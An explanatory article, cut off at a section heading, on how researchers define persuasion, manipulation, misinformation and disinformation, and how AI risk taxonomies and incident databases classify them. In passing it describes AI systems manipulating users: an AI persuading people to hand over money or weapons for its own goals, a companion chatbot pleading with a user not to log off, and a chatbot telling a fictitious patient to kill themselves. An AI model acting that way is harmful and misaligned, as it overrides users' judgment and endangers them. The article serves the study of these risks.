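# Persuasion and manipulation as a category of AI risk, and the place of misinformation in it

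## What misinformation, disinformation, persuasion and manipulation mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write, talk and make images can change what people believe and do. Lists of AI risks often group several such effects under one heading. The heading may include persuasion, which is any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation, which is persuasion that gets around a person's judgment. It may also include disinformation (false content that someone spreads on purpose), impersonation (posing as a particular real person or organisation) and phishing (messages sent under a false identity to get passwords, money or access). It often includes misinformation, which is false content that isn't meant to deceive anyone.

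Misinformation is an odd fit with the other items on that list. A chatbot that gives the wrong deadline for a tax return has misinformed its user, but there may have been no plan to mislead or influence them. Most of the other items require someone acting with intent. Whether misinformation belongs with them depends partly on how the terms are defined, and the terms come from two literatures that developed largely separately, one about false content and the other about influence.

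### False content and the intent behind it

*Information Disorder* (2017), a report by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan for the Council of Europe, supplied the best-known vocabulary for false content. It classifies content by whether it is false and whether the person who shares it means harm. Misinformation is false content shared without meaning harm, while disinformation is shared by someone who knows it is false and means harm. Malinformation is genuine content that someone shares in order to harm, often by making private material public.

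The French presidential election of 2017 included an example of each. After a gunman killed a policeman on the Champs-Élysées, people on social media shared a rumour that a second officer had died, believing it was true. Someone built a copy of the website of the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* and used it to publish a false story that Saudi Arabia was funding the candidate Emmanuel Macron. Two days before the final vote, hackers leaked emails from Macron's campaign.

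Intent to harm and intent to deceive are different tests, and they can classify the same case differently. The hackers may have meant a great deal of harm, but a reader who believed the emails were genuine was right. The information scientist Don Fallis gives a reverse case in *What Is Disinformation?* (2015), in which a friend asks how they look and hears "You look great!" when they do not. The speaker wants to cause a false belief, but out of kindness. On Wardle and Derakhshan's grid, the compliment falls nearest to misinformation, since it is false and nobody means ill. Fallis counts it as disinformation, of a kind he calls altruistic. The same disagreement arises in more serious cases, such as a health ministry that plays down an outbreak to prevent panic, or a fraudster who wants money and bears the victim no malice. Both deceive on purpose, but it would be a stretch to say that either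 aims at harm.

So it is better to ask about the two intents separately. In the rest of this discussion, disinformation is false or misleading content that someone deliberately produces or spreads to deceive or harm. Misinformation is false or misleading content that someone or something produces or passes on without intent to deceive. Some writers use "misinformation" more broadly. Fallis, for example, uses it for inaccurate information from any cause, and treats disinformation as one especially troublesome kind. A reader told that "misinformation" swayed an election needs to know which sense the writer means, because only the broader one includes deliberate campaigns.

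Falsity and intent are less reliable marks of disinformation than these definitions suggest. Fallis requires disinformation to be misleading but not necessarily false, because true statements and accurate images can mislead. In one of his examples, Saint Athanasius's pursuers, who did not recognise him, asked where the traitor Athanasius was, and he truthfully replied, "Not far away." In another, a television commercial used real footage of one roach killer beating another, but the cockroaches came from a strain resistant to the rival's poison. Fallis also doubts that disinformation must be intended to mislead. Many people who spread conspiracy theories believe them, but the websites that carry the theories gain readers, which keeps the theories in circulation. He concludes that disinformation is misleading information that has the function of misleading. It can get that function from a person's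 design, as a lie does, or from a benefit that keeps it in circulation. The *Chicago Tribune*'s 1948 headline "Dewey Defeats Truman" was not disinformation, because it was an honest mistake and no such benefit sustained it.

In *Knowledge and Disinformation*, the philosopher Mona Simion (2023) drops both intent and function from the definition of disinformation. Simion defines it as any communicated content disposed, in normal conditions, to create or increase ignorance among its audience. One supporting case is a village journalist who is sincerely impressed by any disagreement, however isolated. The journalist truthfully reports that some scientists dispute climate change and the safety of vaccines, and viewers then discount what the experts tell them. Another case is an opaque AI system that learns to spread false claims about Covid vaccines, although its designer never meant it to and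 nobody profits.

Simion's AI case shows that false content can spread widely and systematically without anyone planning it, and a public health official would be right to worry about it as much as about a propaganda campaign. But it is a weaker reason to redefine "disinformation". The *Tribune*'s headline also tended to leave its readers ignorant of who had won, so on Simion's account an honest error and a lie would seem to share a name, and people would need a new term to distinguish them. The distinction matters because, as Fallis points out, the clues that someone is lying are likely to differ from the clues that someone is ill-informed. The remedies differ too, since the aim is to deter deceivers but to correct mistaken sources. On the narrow usage, Simion's AI system produces misinformation, possibly of a very harmful kind. The definition is still debated, and Rambod, Samadi and Eslami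 (2026) are looking for a hybrid of Fallis's account and Simion's.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

The terms for different kinds of influence describe how a message works on the person who receives it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, adapts these terms for AI. It divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion uses incentives that a person cannot resist, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way that the person could, at least in theory, resist.

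Persuasion is either rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion appeals to evidence and argument. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and the predictable failures of heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to make most decisions. It leaves people with less control over their own thinking. Deception is manipulation that works by creating false beliefs, but much manipulation involves no deception. For example, someone can exploit a person's loneliness without telling them anything untrue.

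"Persuasion" is therefore a broad, neutral term here. Many philosophers use it only for the rational branch, which makes "manipulative persuasion" a contradiction. The broad sense is more convenient for AI because an experimenter who finds that a chatbot has changed people's minds often cannot tell whether it did so through rational persuasion or manipulation. People often mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about their body.

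Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, keep this scheme as the basis for experiments on how far a model can sway people. They add a test for rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation influences a decision by deliberately circumventing or weakening the person's capacity to reason. They distinguish it from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how options are presented, as when a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level.

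El-Sayed and colleagues also separate two harms. Process harm is disrespect for someone's judgment, and every case of manipulation involves it, even one that fails or turns out well. Outcome harm requires that the person change a belief or a course of action and that the change be bad for them. Rational persuasion has no process harm but can still end in a bad outcome. In their example, good arguments persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, but the person doesn't know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

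The word "deliberately" in the later paper matters because a definition without it can count a plain error as manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues wanted definitions that apply to a model's outputs, and their definition of manipulation doesn't mention intent. It has three conditions. The output is likely to convince users to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour; it does this by exploiting biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making. If the chatbot with the wrong tax deadline gives the date with complete confidence, the user will probably believe it. The answer misrepresents the facts and makes the user's decision worse, so all three conditions, read literally, seem to hold.

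El-Sayed and colleagues probably did not want that result, since the philosophical definition they start from describes manipulation as intentional. But unless the definition requires intent, or something that stands in for it, the clause about misrepresenting information also covers misinformation. Adding that requirement excludes misinformation, but we then have to explain what it would mean for a language model to do anything deliberately.

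### Must manipulation be hidden?

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation between people, let alone by machines. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry published in 2018 and revised in March 2026, sorts the theories into three rough groups. Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses or undermines reason, others that it is a form of trickery, and others that it is pressure that stops short of coercion.

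Noggle's own *Manipulative Actions* (1996) belongs with the trickery theories. He argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal. A belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to whatever is most relevant to the choice. A manipulator tries to make another person fall short of these ideals. This explains why deception is only one kind of manipulation, since a false belief is only one of the faulty states a person can be tricked into. It explains nagging and peer pressure less well, because a teenager who nags for a new phone tricks nobody. In 2025, Noggle proposed that all manipulation induces a mistake, and that under pressure the mistake is to act against one's better judgment. Shlomo Cohen, a critic of that proposal, doubts that any strict definition is possible and treats manipulation as a cluster of features that an influence can have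 to a greater or lesser degree.

Scholars disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden, and the disagreement bears directly on AI. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that it does. They wrote after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that claimed to target voters with advertisements fitted to their personalities. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities as decision-makers. An influence is covert if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Secrecy matters, in their view, because people can allow for influences they know about. A customer who sees that a salesman is flattering them can discount the flattery. They distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open, because people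 who have been manipulated discover it only afterwards.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Michael Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, and he gives counterexamples to the view that it does. In one, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous and tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terrible and cancels. Mike's tactic may be obvious to her, but it works anyway. In another case, a woman who is nearly thirty sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how targeted advertising works because it is her job, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

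Klenk also has an argument that does not rest on intuitions about cases. If manipulation must be successfully hidden, then whether Mike manipulates Janice depends on whether she notices. If she noticed through a lucky guess, Mike would not have manipulated her, although he did the same thing for the same reasons. It would also follow that the remedy is to teach the public to be more alert, a conclusion that suits manipulators.

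Susser and colleagues anticipated the objection about guilt trips. They suspect that in such cases someone usually tries to apply guilt covertly and fails to conceal it. That seems right about a salesman whose customer sees through him, but it does not fit the case of Janice, where Mike got what he wanted and had no need to conceal anything. Nor would it fit a companion chatbot that pleads with a user not to log off. An on-screen notice that the app makes emotional appeals would remove the secrecy, but the appeals might work as well as before. For a category of AI risk, then, it is better to treat secrecy as something that often makes manipulation more effective than as part of what manipulation is. El-Sayed and colleagues in effect do this. They describe manipulation as relying on covert tactics, and note that Klenk disputes this, but none of their three conditions mentions secrecy.

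Klenk's replacement has its own drawback, which is its breadth. He proposes that manipulation is careless influence: the manipulator wants you to do something and picks a method without caring whether it shows you any reason you might have to do it. (Klenk's later *Rethinking Manipulation* uses "indifferent" instead, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators take great pains.) Klenk's definition covers Mike and the advertisers, but also parents who coax small children into their coats and the cafeteria manager with the fruit. Klenk allows that coercion may turn out to be a form of manipulation too. He accepts this breadth because he does not think manipulation is always wrong. Someone listing *risks* has more reason to keep the category small. The definition of manipulation as persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason includes both hidden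 and open tactics but excludes coercion.

### Five questions

The names overlap too much to sort cases on their own. Five questions do it better:

1. Is the content false or misleading?
2. Does anyone intend to deceive?
3. Does the influence bypass or weaken reasoning?
4. Is the source's identity false?
5. How large is the harm?

The fourth question identifies impersonation and phishing, which depend on a lie about who is speaking. The rest of the message may be accurate. For example, a phishing email that appears to come from your bank may correctly warn you that criminals are trying to steal your savings.

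| Case | False or misleading? | Intent to deceive? | Bypasses or weakens reasoning? | False identity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The *Tribune* announces Dewey's victory | Yes | No | No | No |
| A chatbot gives the wrong tax deadline | Yes | No | No | No |
| "You look great!" | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a false belief | No |
| The Saudi funding story on the copy of *Le Soir* | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a false belief | Yes |
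| Mike's guilt trip | No | No | Yes | No |
| Genuine emails from Macron's campaign leak | No | No | No | No |
| A doctor sets out the evidence for an operation | No | No | No | No |

The last two rows are identical, although the leak and the consultation are clearly different. Only the question of harm separates them. The table has no column for harm because harm varies among cases of the same kind. A chatbot that gives someone the wrong deadline may cause a small fine, while the same sort of error about a dose of medicine may kill. The type of harm also matters. A company that includes a risk in its safety framework only above some threshold of severity is counting outcomes, and may never count process harm.

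The third column is hard to apply to lies, because a person who is lied to can still reason well. Susser and colleagues describe someone who gets their partner to clean the house by pretending that the partner's mother is about to visit. The partner reasons correctly from a false premise. Someone who believes an honest mistake in a newspaper does the same, and neither can tell from their own reasoning whether they were lied to. If the lie weakens reasoning and the mistake does not, the difference must be in the speaker, who chose the false premise for its effect in the first case and got a fact wrong in the second. The process test therefore needs the intent test to identify manipulation by lying.

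Even so, neither misinformation nor manipulation contains the other. Misinformation is defined by its content and the lack of any intent to deceive, whereas manipulation is defined by how it influences people, so its content can be entirely true. Mike and his wife, for example, really would be sick with fear. A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation can accurately say that 90 per cent of patients survive, without mentioning that 10 per cent die, and there is some evidence that patients choose the operation more often when it is described that way.

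A single message can also involve both misinformation and manipulation. Suppose a man believes a false rumour about a poisoned water supply and forwards it to his neighbours in the most frightening terms he can find, so that they will act before they think. The rumour is misinformation because it is false and he doesn't mean to deceive them, but the way he spreads it is manipulative because he is trying to bypass their judgment. Klenk goes further, arguing that people often share fake news to show which group they belong to, with little concern for whether it is true and no particular wish that anyone believe a falsehood. He thinks this resembles manipulation more than deception. If so, some false content without a deceiver still has a manipulator behind it, as the rumour does. Nothing in the chatbot's answer about the tax deadline indicates a manipulator behind it.

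## How AI risk taxonomies separate misinformation from deliberate deception

Most of the best-known AI risk taxonomies separate a chatbot's mistakes from deliberate deception, such as a propaganda campaign, though the boundary varies between them. A chatbot that changes someone's mind without saying anything false is harder to classify.

The differences are easiest to see by running the same five cases through each list:

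- Case A: A chatbot invents a dangerous interaction between two common medicines and tells a user never to take them together.
- Case B: The user believes this and warns friends in good faith.
- Case C: A covert campaign spreads the same claim, knowing that it is false.
- Case D: A caller with the cloned voice of a company's chief executive asks an employee to make a payment.
- Case E: A chatbot shifts someone's vote using only true facts, selected to favour one candidate.

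Cases A, B and C involve the same false claim, and a patient who stops taking a medicine because of it suffers the same harm no matter who passed it on. In the phone call, the speaker's claimed identity may be the only thing that is false.

### Misinformation harms and malicious uses

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) sorts the risks of language models, the systems behind chatbots, into six areas, and lists "misinformation harms" separately from "malicious uses". Many later lists follow the pattern it set.

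A shorter version by Weidinger and colleagues (2022) distinguishes misinformation harms from malicious uses by the user's intent. Misinformation harms arise when a model produces false, misleading or poor-quality information "without malicious intent of the user". If people intentionally use a model to cause harm, the paper classes this as malicious use, which includes disinformation, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The covert campaign and the cloned voice are therefore malicious uses, while the invented drug interaction is a misinformation harm, as is one of the paper's own examples, a wrong dosage that leads a user to harm themselves.

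The case for a separate misinformation class is that language models can produce falsehoods nobody intended. A model learns which sentences are likely, and likelihood is a poor guide to truth. "Birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly", for example, are nearly the same string of words. Even a model trained only on true sentences could therefore produce false ones. The remedies also differ. Against misinformation, Weidinger and colleagues suggest models that look facts up in a separate body of text, cite their sources, or decline to answer in sensitive fields such as medicine. Against malicious use, they mainly suggest limiting and monitoring access. Having a model cite its sources does little to stop a propagandist who deliberately asks it for false claims.

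The same text can fall into either class. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that telling whether a fake news story is for entertainment or for a disinformation campaign may require knowing the user's intentions, and that finding these out may be impractical or invade the user's privacy. This is a serious problem for someone classifying a real event from a screenshot, but not much of one for someone listing risks in advance, who can stipulate what the user wants.

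The two categories also overlap, because the definition of misinformation harms excludes malice, while the definition of disinformation requires an intent to mislead. A well-meant deception, such as a health ministry's false reassurances about an outbreak, therefore fits both.

Some of the material that Weidinger and colleagues classify as misinformation isn't false information. They include an incident in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves. It replied, "I think you should." The advice is appalling, but not because it misstates a fact.

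### How the MIT repository classifies a risk

For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched for published lists of AI risks and classified the risks in them under a single scheme. Their group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has kept adding to the database. The first release, in August 2024, held about 770 risk categories from 43 documents. The fourth, in December 2025, added nine frameworks and about 200 categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* puts the current total at more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. The percentages below come from the April 2025 release, which had 1,612 risks from 65 documents.

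A coder first asks three causal questions about each risk:

1. Entity: does a human or an AI system cause it?
2. Intent: is it intentional or unintentional?
3. Timing: does it arise before the system is deployed or afterwards?

Each question also allows the answer "other", for risks where the source is vague or covers both possibilities. For the invented drug interaction, the answers are AI, unintentional and after deployment, a combination that accounts for 15 per cent of all risks in the database. For the covert campaign, they are human, intentional and after deployment, which accounts for 18 per cent. These are the two most common combinations.

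Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which avoids having to decide whether a language model can act deliberately. But this definition can also cover falsehoods that nobody meant anyone to believe. Suppose a company knows that its chatbot invents one answer in fifty and releases it anyway. The invented answers are an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, even though nobody at the company wants users to believe them. Read literally, the definition makes them intentional, though Slattery and colleagues probably wouldn't call them that, since their own example is an AI that someone has programmed to act deceptively.

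The coder then puts the risk in one of seven domains, which divide into 24 subdomains. Eight relate to persuasion, manipulation or false content. The table leaves out the "other" answers, so the figures for cause and intent do not always add up to 100.

| Subdomain | Share of all risks | Share of documents | Caused by AI | Caused by humans | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
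| 3.1 False or misleading information | 3% | 37% | 90% | 2% | 10% | 71% |
| 3.2 Pollution of the information ecosystem | 1% | 16% | 44% | 28% | 6% | 44% |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 6% | 51% | 12% | 70% | 90% | 0% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 5% | 40% | 6% | 79% | 81% | 1% |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 4% | 32% | 22% | 45% | 12% | 61% |
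| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | 3% | 33% | 26% | 29% | 16% | 39% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 7% | 48% | 72% | 9% | 50% | 13% |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 4% | 25% | 91% | 7% | 69% | 15% |

Most of the sharp contrast between false information (3.1) and the two subdomains for malicious actors (4.1 and 4.3) comes from their definitions. Subdomain 3.1 covers AI systems that "inadvertently" generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information, and domain 4 is explicitly about malicious actors. It is more surprising that a tenth of the risks under 3.1 are coded as intentional. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its original source presented it, with a single reviewer per risk, so the table describes how people write about risks, not how often they occur.

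Slattery and colleagues built the repository's domains by starting from Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy, fitting in as many risks as they could and adding categories for the rest. The repository's division between misinformation and malicious use comes from that taxonomy, so the agreement between the two schemes is not independent evidence that the division is right.

Misinformation is the least discussed of the seven domains in Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy. It accounts for 4 per cent of the risks and appears in 46 per cent of the documents, compared with 16 and 71 per cent for malicious actors. Part of the gap comes from a coding rule that puts each risk only in its single most relevant category. Slattery and colleagues say that AI-generated disinformation could belong to both domains, but it usually goes under malicious actors, where it has its own subdomain. Counting it in both would have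 made misinformation look like a bigger topic.

Impersonation and phishing mostly belong in 4.3, which includes posing as a trusted person for money. That subdomain is broad and also covers blackmail, humiliating or sexual imagery, and students passing off AI-written essays as their own. The longer description of 4.1, however, gives phishing as an example of how AI can make disinformation more personalised and convincing, so two careful coders could reasonably put the same phishing email in different subdomains.

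Two of the codes can also cause confusion because the current website has swapped them, so that fraud is now 4.2 and cyberattacks are 4.3. The 2025 version of the paper and the incident data discussed below use the older order, with cyberattacks as 4.2 and fraud as 4.3, and so does this discussion.

### Where persuasion by the AI itself goes

Domain 4 covers people using AI to influence others. The repository has no equivalent subdomain for persuasion by the AI itself, though parts of that topic appear in domains 5 and 7.

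Subdomain 7.2, on dangerous capabilities, refers to persuasion and manipulation most directly. It lists them alongside weapons development, cyber-offence and self-proliferation (a system's ability to make and spread copies of itself). Slattery and colleagues describe a system that can convince people to believe irrational or false things or to behave dangerously. Subdomain 7.1 covers an AI that uses such a capability for its own goals, for example by talking someone into giving it access to money or weapons. Subdomain 5.1 covers users who trust or depend on a system too much, including the risk that malicious actors exploit this trust to manipulate them. Subdomain 5.2 covers people who lose control over their own decisions, including through an AI that gradually steers their lives away from what they wanted.

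These subdomains classify different kinds of things. A capability is something a system could do, overreliance is a user's state, and a loss of autonomy is an outcome. A single conversation could involve all three. A lonely user may come to depend on a companion chatbot (5.1) that is very persuasive (7.2), and then drop their friends on its advice (5.2).

The chatbot that shifts a vote with true facts could fit several subdomains. If a political party set it up to do so, the case fits 4.1, which covers propaganda and attempts to manipulate political processes. If nobody planned it, the case might fit 5.2 or 7.2, though 7.2 covers potential for mass harm, so it might apply to a million changed votes but not to one. The case could also fit 3.1, "False or *misleading* information", because true statements can mislead, as Fallis pointed out. The right subdomain therefore depends on who wanted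 the result, how many people it affected and whether the selection of facts was misleading, and a reader of the conversation may not be able to tell any of these.

Both taxonomies sort mainly by intent, but they describe the harm of misinformation in terms that also fit manipulation. According to the repository's definition of 3.1, false information can "undermine" users' autonomy, and Weidinger and colleagues write that a false belief caused by a model may threaten personal autonomy. Damage to autonomy is also the standard objection to manipulation. Someone who sorted by the harm to the person would therefore put the invented drug interaction close to manipulation, rather than in a different domain as sorting by intent does.

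Risk lists that focus on catastrophes tend to omit misinformation. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and others, treats persuasion and manipulation as dangerous capabilities. When Slattery and colleagues coded the paper, they found risks in only two subdomains, 7.2 (dangerous capabilities) and the one for cyberattacks and weapons, and none under misinformation. Companies face a similar choice about whether to include misinformation in their safety frameworks, which also focus on severe harm.

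### Lists that draw the line elsewhere

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 600-1, which lists twelve risks from generative AI. One, called confabulation, covers false content that a system states with confidence. Another, called information integrity, covers content that blurs fact and fiction or that could be used in large campaigns of misinformation or disinformation.

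NIST puts misinformation and disinformation in the same class, information integrity. It distinguishes producing an error from circulating false content, regardless of intent. When a chatbot invents a drug interaction, the error is a confabulation. It becomes a matter of information integrity when the user passes it on to friends, or when a covert campaign knowingly spreads the same claim.

A practical advantage of this approach is that a hospital can measure how often its chatbot confabulates without having to know what anyone intended. But no one can tell from the information integrity class alone how much lying is going on, because it includes both lies and sincere mistakes. Fraud also doesn't clearly belong in any one NIST category. Slattery and colleagues found NIST risks that matched their subdomains for false information (3.1), disinformation (4.1) and overreliance (5.1), but none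 that matched fraud and scams (4.3). NIST mentions phishing under information security and synthetic media under information integrity, and the case of the cloned executive could go under either.

Nahema Marchal and colleagues, mostly at Google, took the opposite approach in *Generative AI Misuse* (2024). They worked from about 200 reported cases of people misusing generative AI and separated the tactic in each case from the goal. The paper's scope excludes both the invented drug interaction and the user who repeats it, because neither involves misuse. Slattery and colleagues coded every risk in the paper as intentional and caused by humans, and found no misinformation risks in it.

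Separating tactics from goals handles impersonation better than the MIT scheme does, because people use false identities for various purposes. One caller clones an executive's voice to steal money, and another clones a candidate's voice to tell supporters that the election has moved to Thursday. Marchal and colleagues classify both as impersonation, but give the first the goal of fraud and the second the goal of manipulating opinion or behaviour. The MIT scheme puts the first in 4.3 and would probably put the second in 4.1, which hides that the same defence (checking who is calling) works against both.

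The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The malicious use section has a chapter on influence and manipulation and another on AI-generated content and criminal activity. The report covers reliability under malfunctions and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, and it has no separate chapter on misinformation.

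Earlier editions had the same feature. Slattery and colleagues coded the 2024 interim report and the 2025 report, and found no risk in either that belonged under misinformation. They placed at least one risk from the 2025 report under 7.3, a lack of capability or robustness. The reports therefore treat a chatbot that invents a drug interaction as having much the same problem as one that writes faulty code. That seems a fair description of what went wrong inside the system, but it leaves out what happens when people who never used the chatbot start to believe the claim.

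### The five cases compared

Most of the placements below are inferences from each scheme's definitions, since the schemes do not discuss these exact cases.

| Case | Weidinger (2022) | MIT repository | NIST AI 600-1 | Marchal and colleagues | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A chatbot invents a drug interaction | Misinformation harms | 3.1 False or misleading information | Confabulation | Out of scope | Malfunction (reliability) |
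| B. Its user repeats it in good faith | Misinformation harms, as a later effect | 3.1 at best, with a human cause | Information integrity | Out of scope | No clear place |
| C. A covert campaign spreads it knowingly | Malicious uses | 4.1 Disinformation and influence at scale | Information integrity | Misuse to manipulate opinion | Malicious use (influence and manipulation) |
| D. A cloned executive asks for a payment | Malicious uses | 4.3 Fraud and scams | Information security or information integrity | Impersonation, for fraud | Malicious use (criminal activity) |
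| E. A chatbot shifts a vote with true facts | Human-computer interaction harms, at best | 3.1, 4.1, 5.2 or 7.2 | No clear place | Misuse, if someone deployed it for this | Malicious use or a systemic risk to autonomy |

All of these taxonomies separate false information that a chatbot makes up from covert campaigns to deceive people, though NIST's uses a different test to tell them apart. This is reasonably good evidence that people who work on AI risk find the distinction useful, but the MIT taxonomy took it from Weidinger's, so those two aren't independent evidence.

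The cloned executive is also easy to classify. All the taxonomies except NIST's treat it as deliberate misuse, and they differ only in whether they name it after the method or the aim.

These taxonomies mostly leave out the user who repeats a chatbot's false claim in good faith. They list what AI systems do and what people do with AI systems, and repeating a claim to a friend is neither. In the MIT figures, only 2 per cent of the risks under false information have a human cause. Yet repetition may cause most of the harm, because the chatbot's answer reaches one person, who can see that it came from a chatbot, while that person's friends hear it from someone they trust. Only NIST's information integrity class clearly covers this case, and it does not distinguish the user from a propagandist.

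The other gap, which has a different cause, appears when a chatbot shifts someone's vote using true facts. Misinformation classes cover false or misleading content, and malicious-use classes cover harm that someone intends. A chatbot that has picked up a tendency to favour one side may fit neither. Persuasion by an AI system may therefore lack a deceiver, as misinformation does, which weakens the case for treating misinformation as the exception among these risks. In both cases, the cause is how the system behaves by default. An analyst who classifies persuasion and manipulation under "malicious use" will tend to overlook that cause.

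### How the sorting affects incident counts

Classification matters most when people count incidents. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm, or near harm, from AI. Its *MIT* page applies the MIT scheme to 988 incidents, nearly all of which occurred after deployment. A language model assigned the categories.

It put 283 incidents under malicious actors and 109 under misinformation. By subdomain, it put 193 under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, 105 under false or misleading information, and 84 under disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. The number that count as AI misinformation depends on the definition. The narrow definition, which excludes deliberate deception, gives about 105. Someone who uses the word for false content from any cause, as Fallis does, would add most of the disinformation incidents and get up to 189. Someone who also includes scams,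 because they mislead people, could get as many as 382, or nearly two-fifths of the total.

Even the total for fraud includes other harms, because category 4.3 also covers sexual deepfakes and plagiarism. The AI Incident Database (2026) groups new incidents differently in its roundup for May to July. It keeps scams and impersonation apart from synthetic sexual imagery, and has separate groups for political misinformation and for errors in legal and other formal records. According to the roundup, the groups are editorial and don't measure how often each harm occurs.

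The labels for intent are also hard to interpret. The model tagged 416 of the 988 incidents as intentional, but attributed only 281 to humans and eight to "other", so it must have tagged at least 127 as both intentional and caused by AI. Some of these may be deepfakes that it attributed to the AI tool instead of the person using it. The 416 figure is therefore not a reliable count of cases in which a person set out to deceive.

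Persuasion by AI systems barely appears. Of the 261 incidents in domain 7, 253 are failures of capability or robustness, which leaves eight for everything else in the domain, including dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue their own goals. The five largest domains account for 948 incidents, so human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harm can have at most 40 between them. These counts would look much the same whether AI systems rarely or often manipulate people in harmful ways. Unlike a fraud victim, who notices that money is missing, a voter who has heard a selection of true facts has nothing to report and gives journalists nothing to write about.

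More recent data show the same pattern. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that now covers 1,600 incidents. Malicious actors are still the largest domain, and the vast majority of incidents in it fall into the subdomain of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. That subdomain's share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the shares classed as intentional and as caused by humans. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, written for *TIME*, Booth (2026) found that reports of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025.

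These figures are weak evidence that chatbots have become more truthful and people more dishonest, though chatbots may have become more truthful. The figures count news stories, and a chatbot's mistake is less newsworthy than it was in 2023. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that journalists cover only a subset of incidents and that not all of those reach the database. Simon Mylius, who worked on the classification tool, said that single incidents of disinformation and misinformation are less obvious than other harms but add up to a good deal. Incident counts are therefore a poor measure of a harm that consists of millions of small errors.

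Incident monitors also differ in what they count as one incident. In the separate monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025) treats news coverage of how often chatbots give false answers as an AI incident, because the outputs had already harmed communities. Coverage of a pattern across many answers can therefore produce the same kind of entry as a single phone scam. The false claims included propaganda, which makes the entry even harder to classify, because the people who planted it meant to deceive, while the chatbot passed on a falsehood much as the user in case B does.

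Each incident also gets only one domain, although Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) acknowledge in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* that many incidents span several. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a Facebook video, apparently altered with AI, in which a well-known Nigerian news anchor seems to report that a doctor has found a drug that cures high blood pressure in three days. The video contains false medical information and impersonates a real person. It is also a fraud if someone made it to sell the drug, and many of the people who shared it may have believed it. A coder has to choose one of these descriptions, and the totals then omit the others. Since the rule favours the most relevant category, and a suspected fraudster usually seems more relevant than a false statement, coders will probably choose another category over misinformation in most of these cases.

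The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of its automatic classification. Two reviewers classified ten incidents independently and then agreed on a final answer for each, and the team compared eight language models with those answers. On the choice of domain, most of the models came close to the level of agreement between the two reviewers. That is encouraging for the tracker as a whole, but it is almost no evidence of how well the models separate misinformation from deliberate deception. The sample had one incident from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three largest, so it included only one misinformation incident and two involving malicious actors. With ten incidents, one changed answer would move a model's score by ten percentage points.

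The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that future versions could score each incident's relevance to all seven domains instead of assigning it to one. The blood-pressure video could then count towards both misinformation and malicious actors. The domain totals would no longer add up to the number of incidents, and it would be harder to summarize trends with claims such as "misinformation fell last year". But researchers could count how many incidents involved false content and, separately, how many involved someone who meant to deceive.

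## How AI persuasion and manipulation are measured

Because incident reports miss most persuasion, researchers study it by experiment. They measure efficacy, which is how far an AI's attempts change people's beliefs or behaviour, and propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Experiments published in 2026 found that chatbots can out-persuade champion debaters, and that using manipulative tactics more often does not reliably make a chatbot more persuasive.

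### The standard experiment

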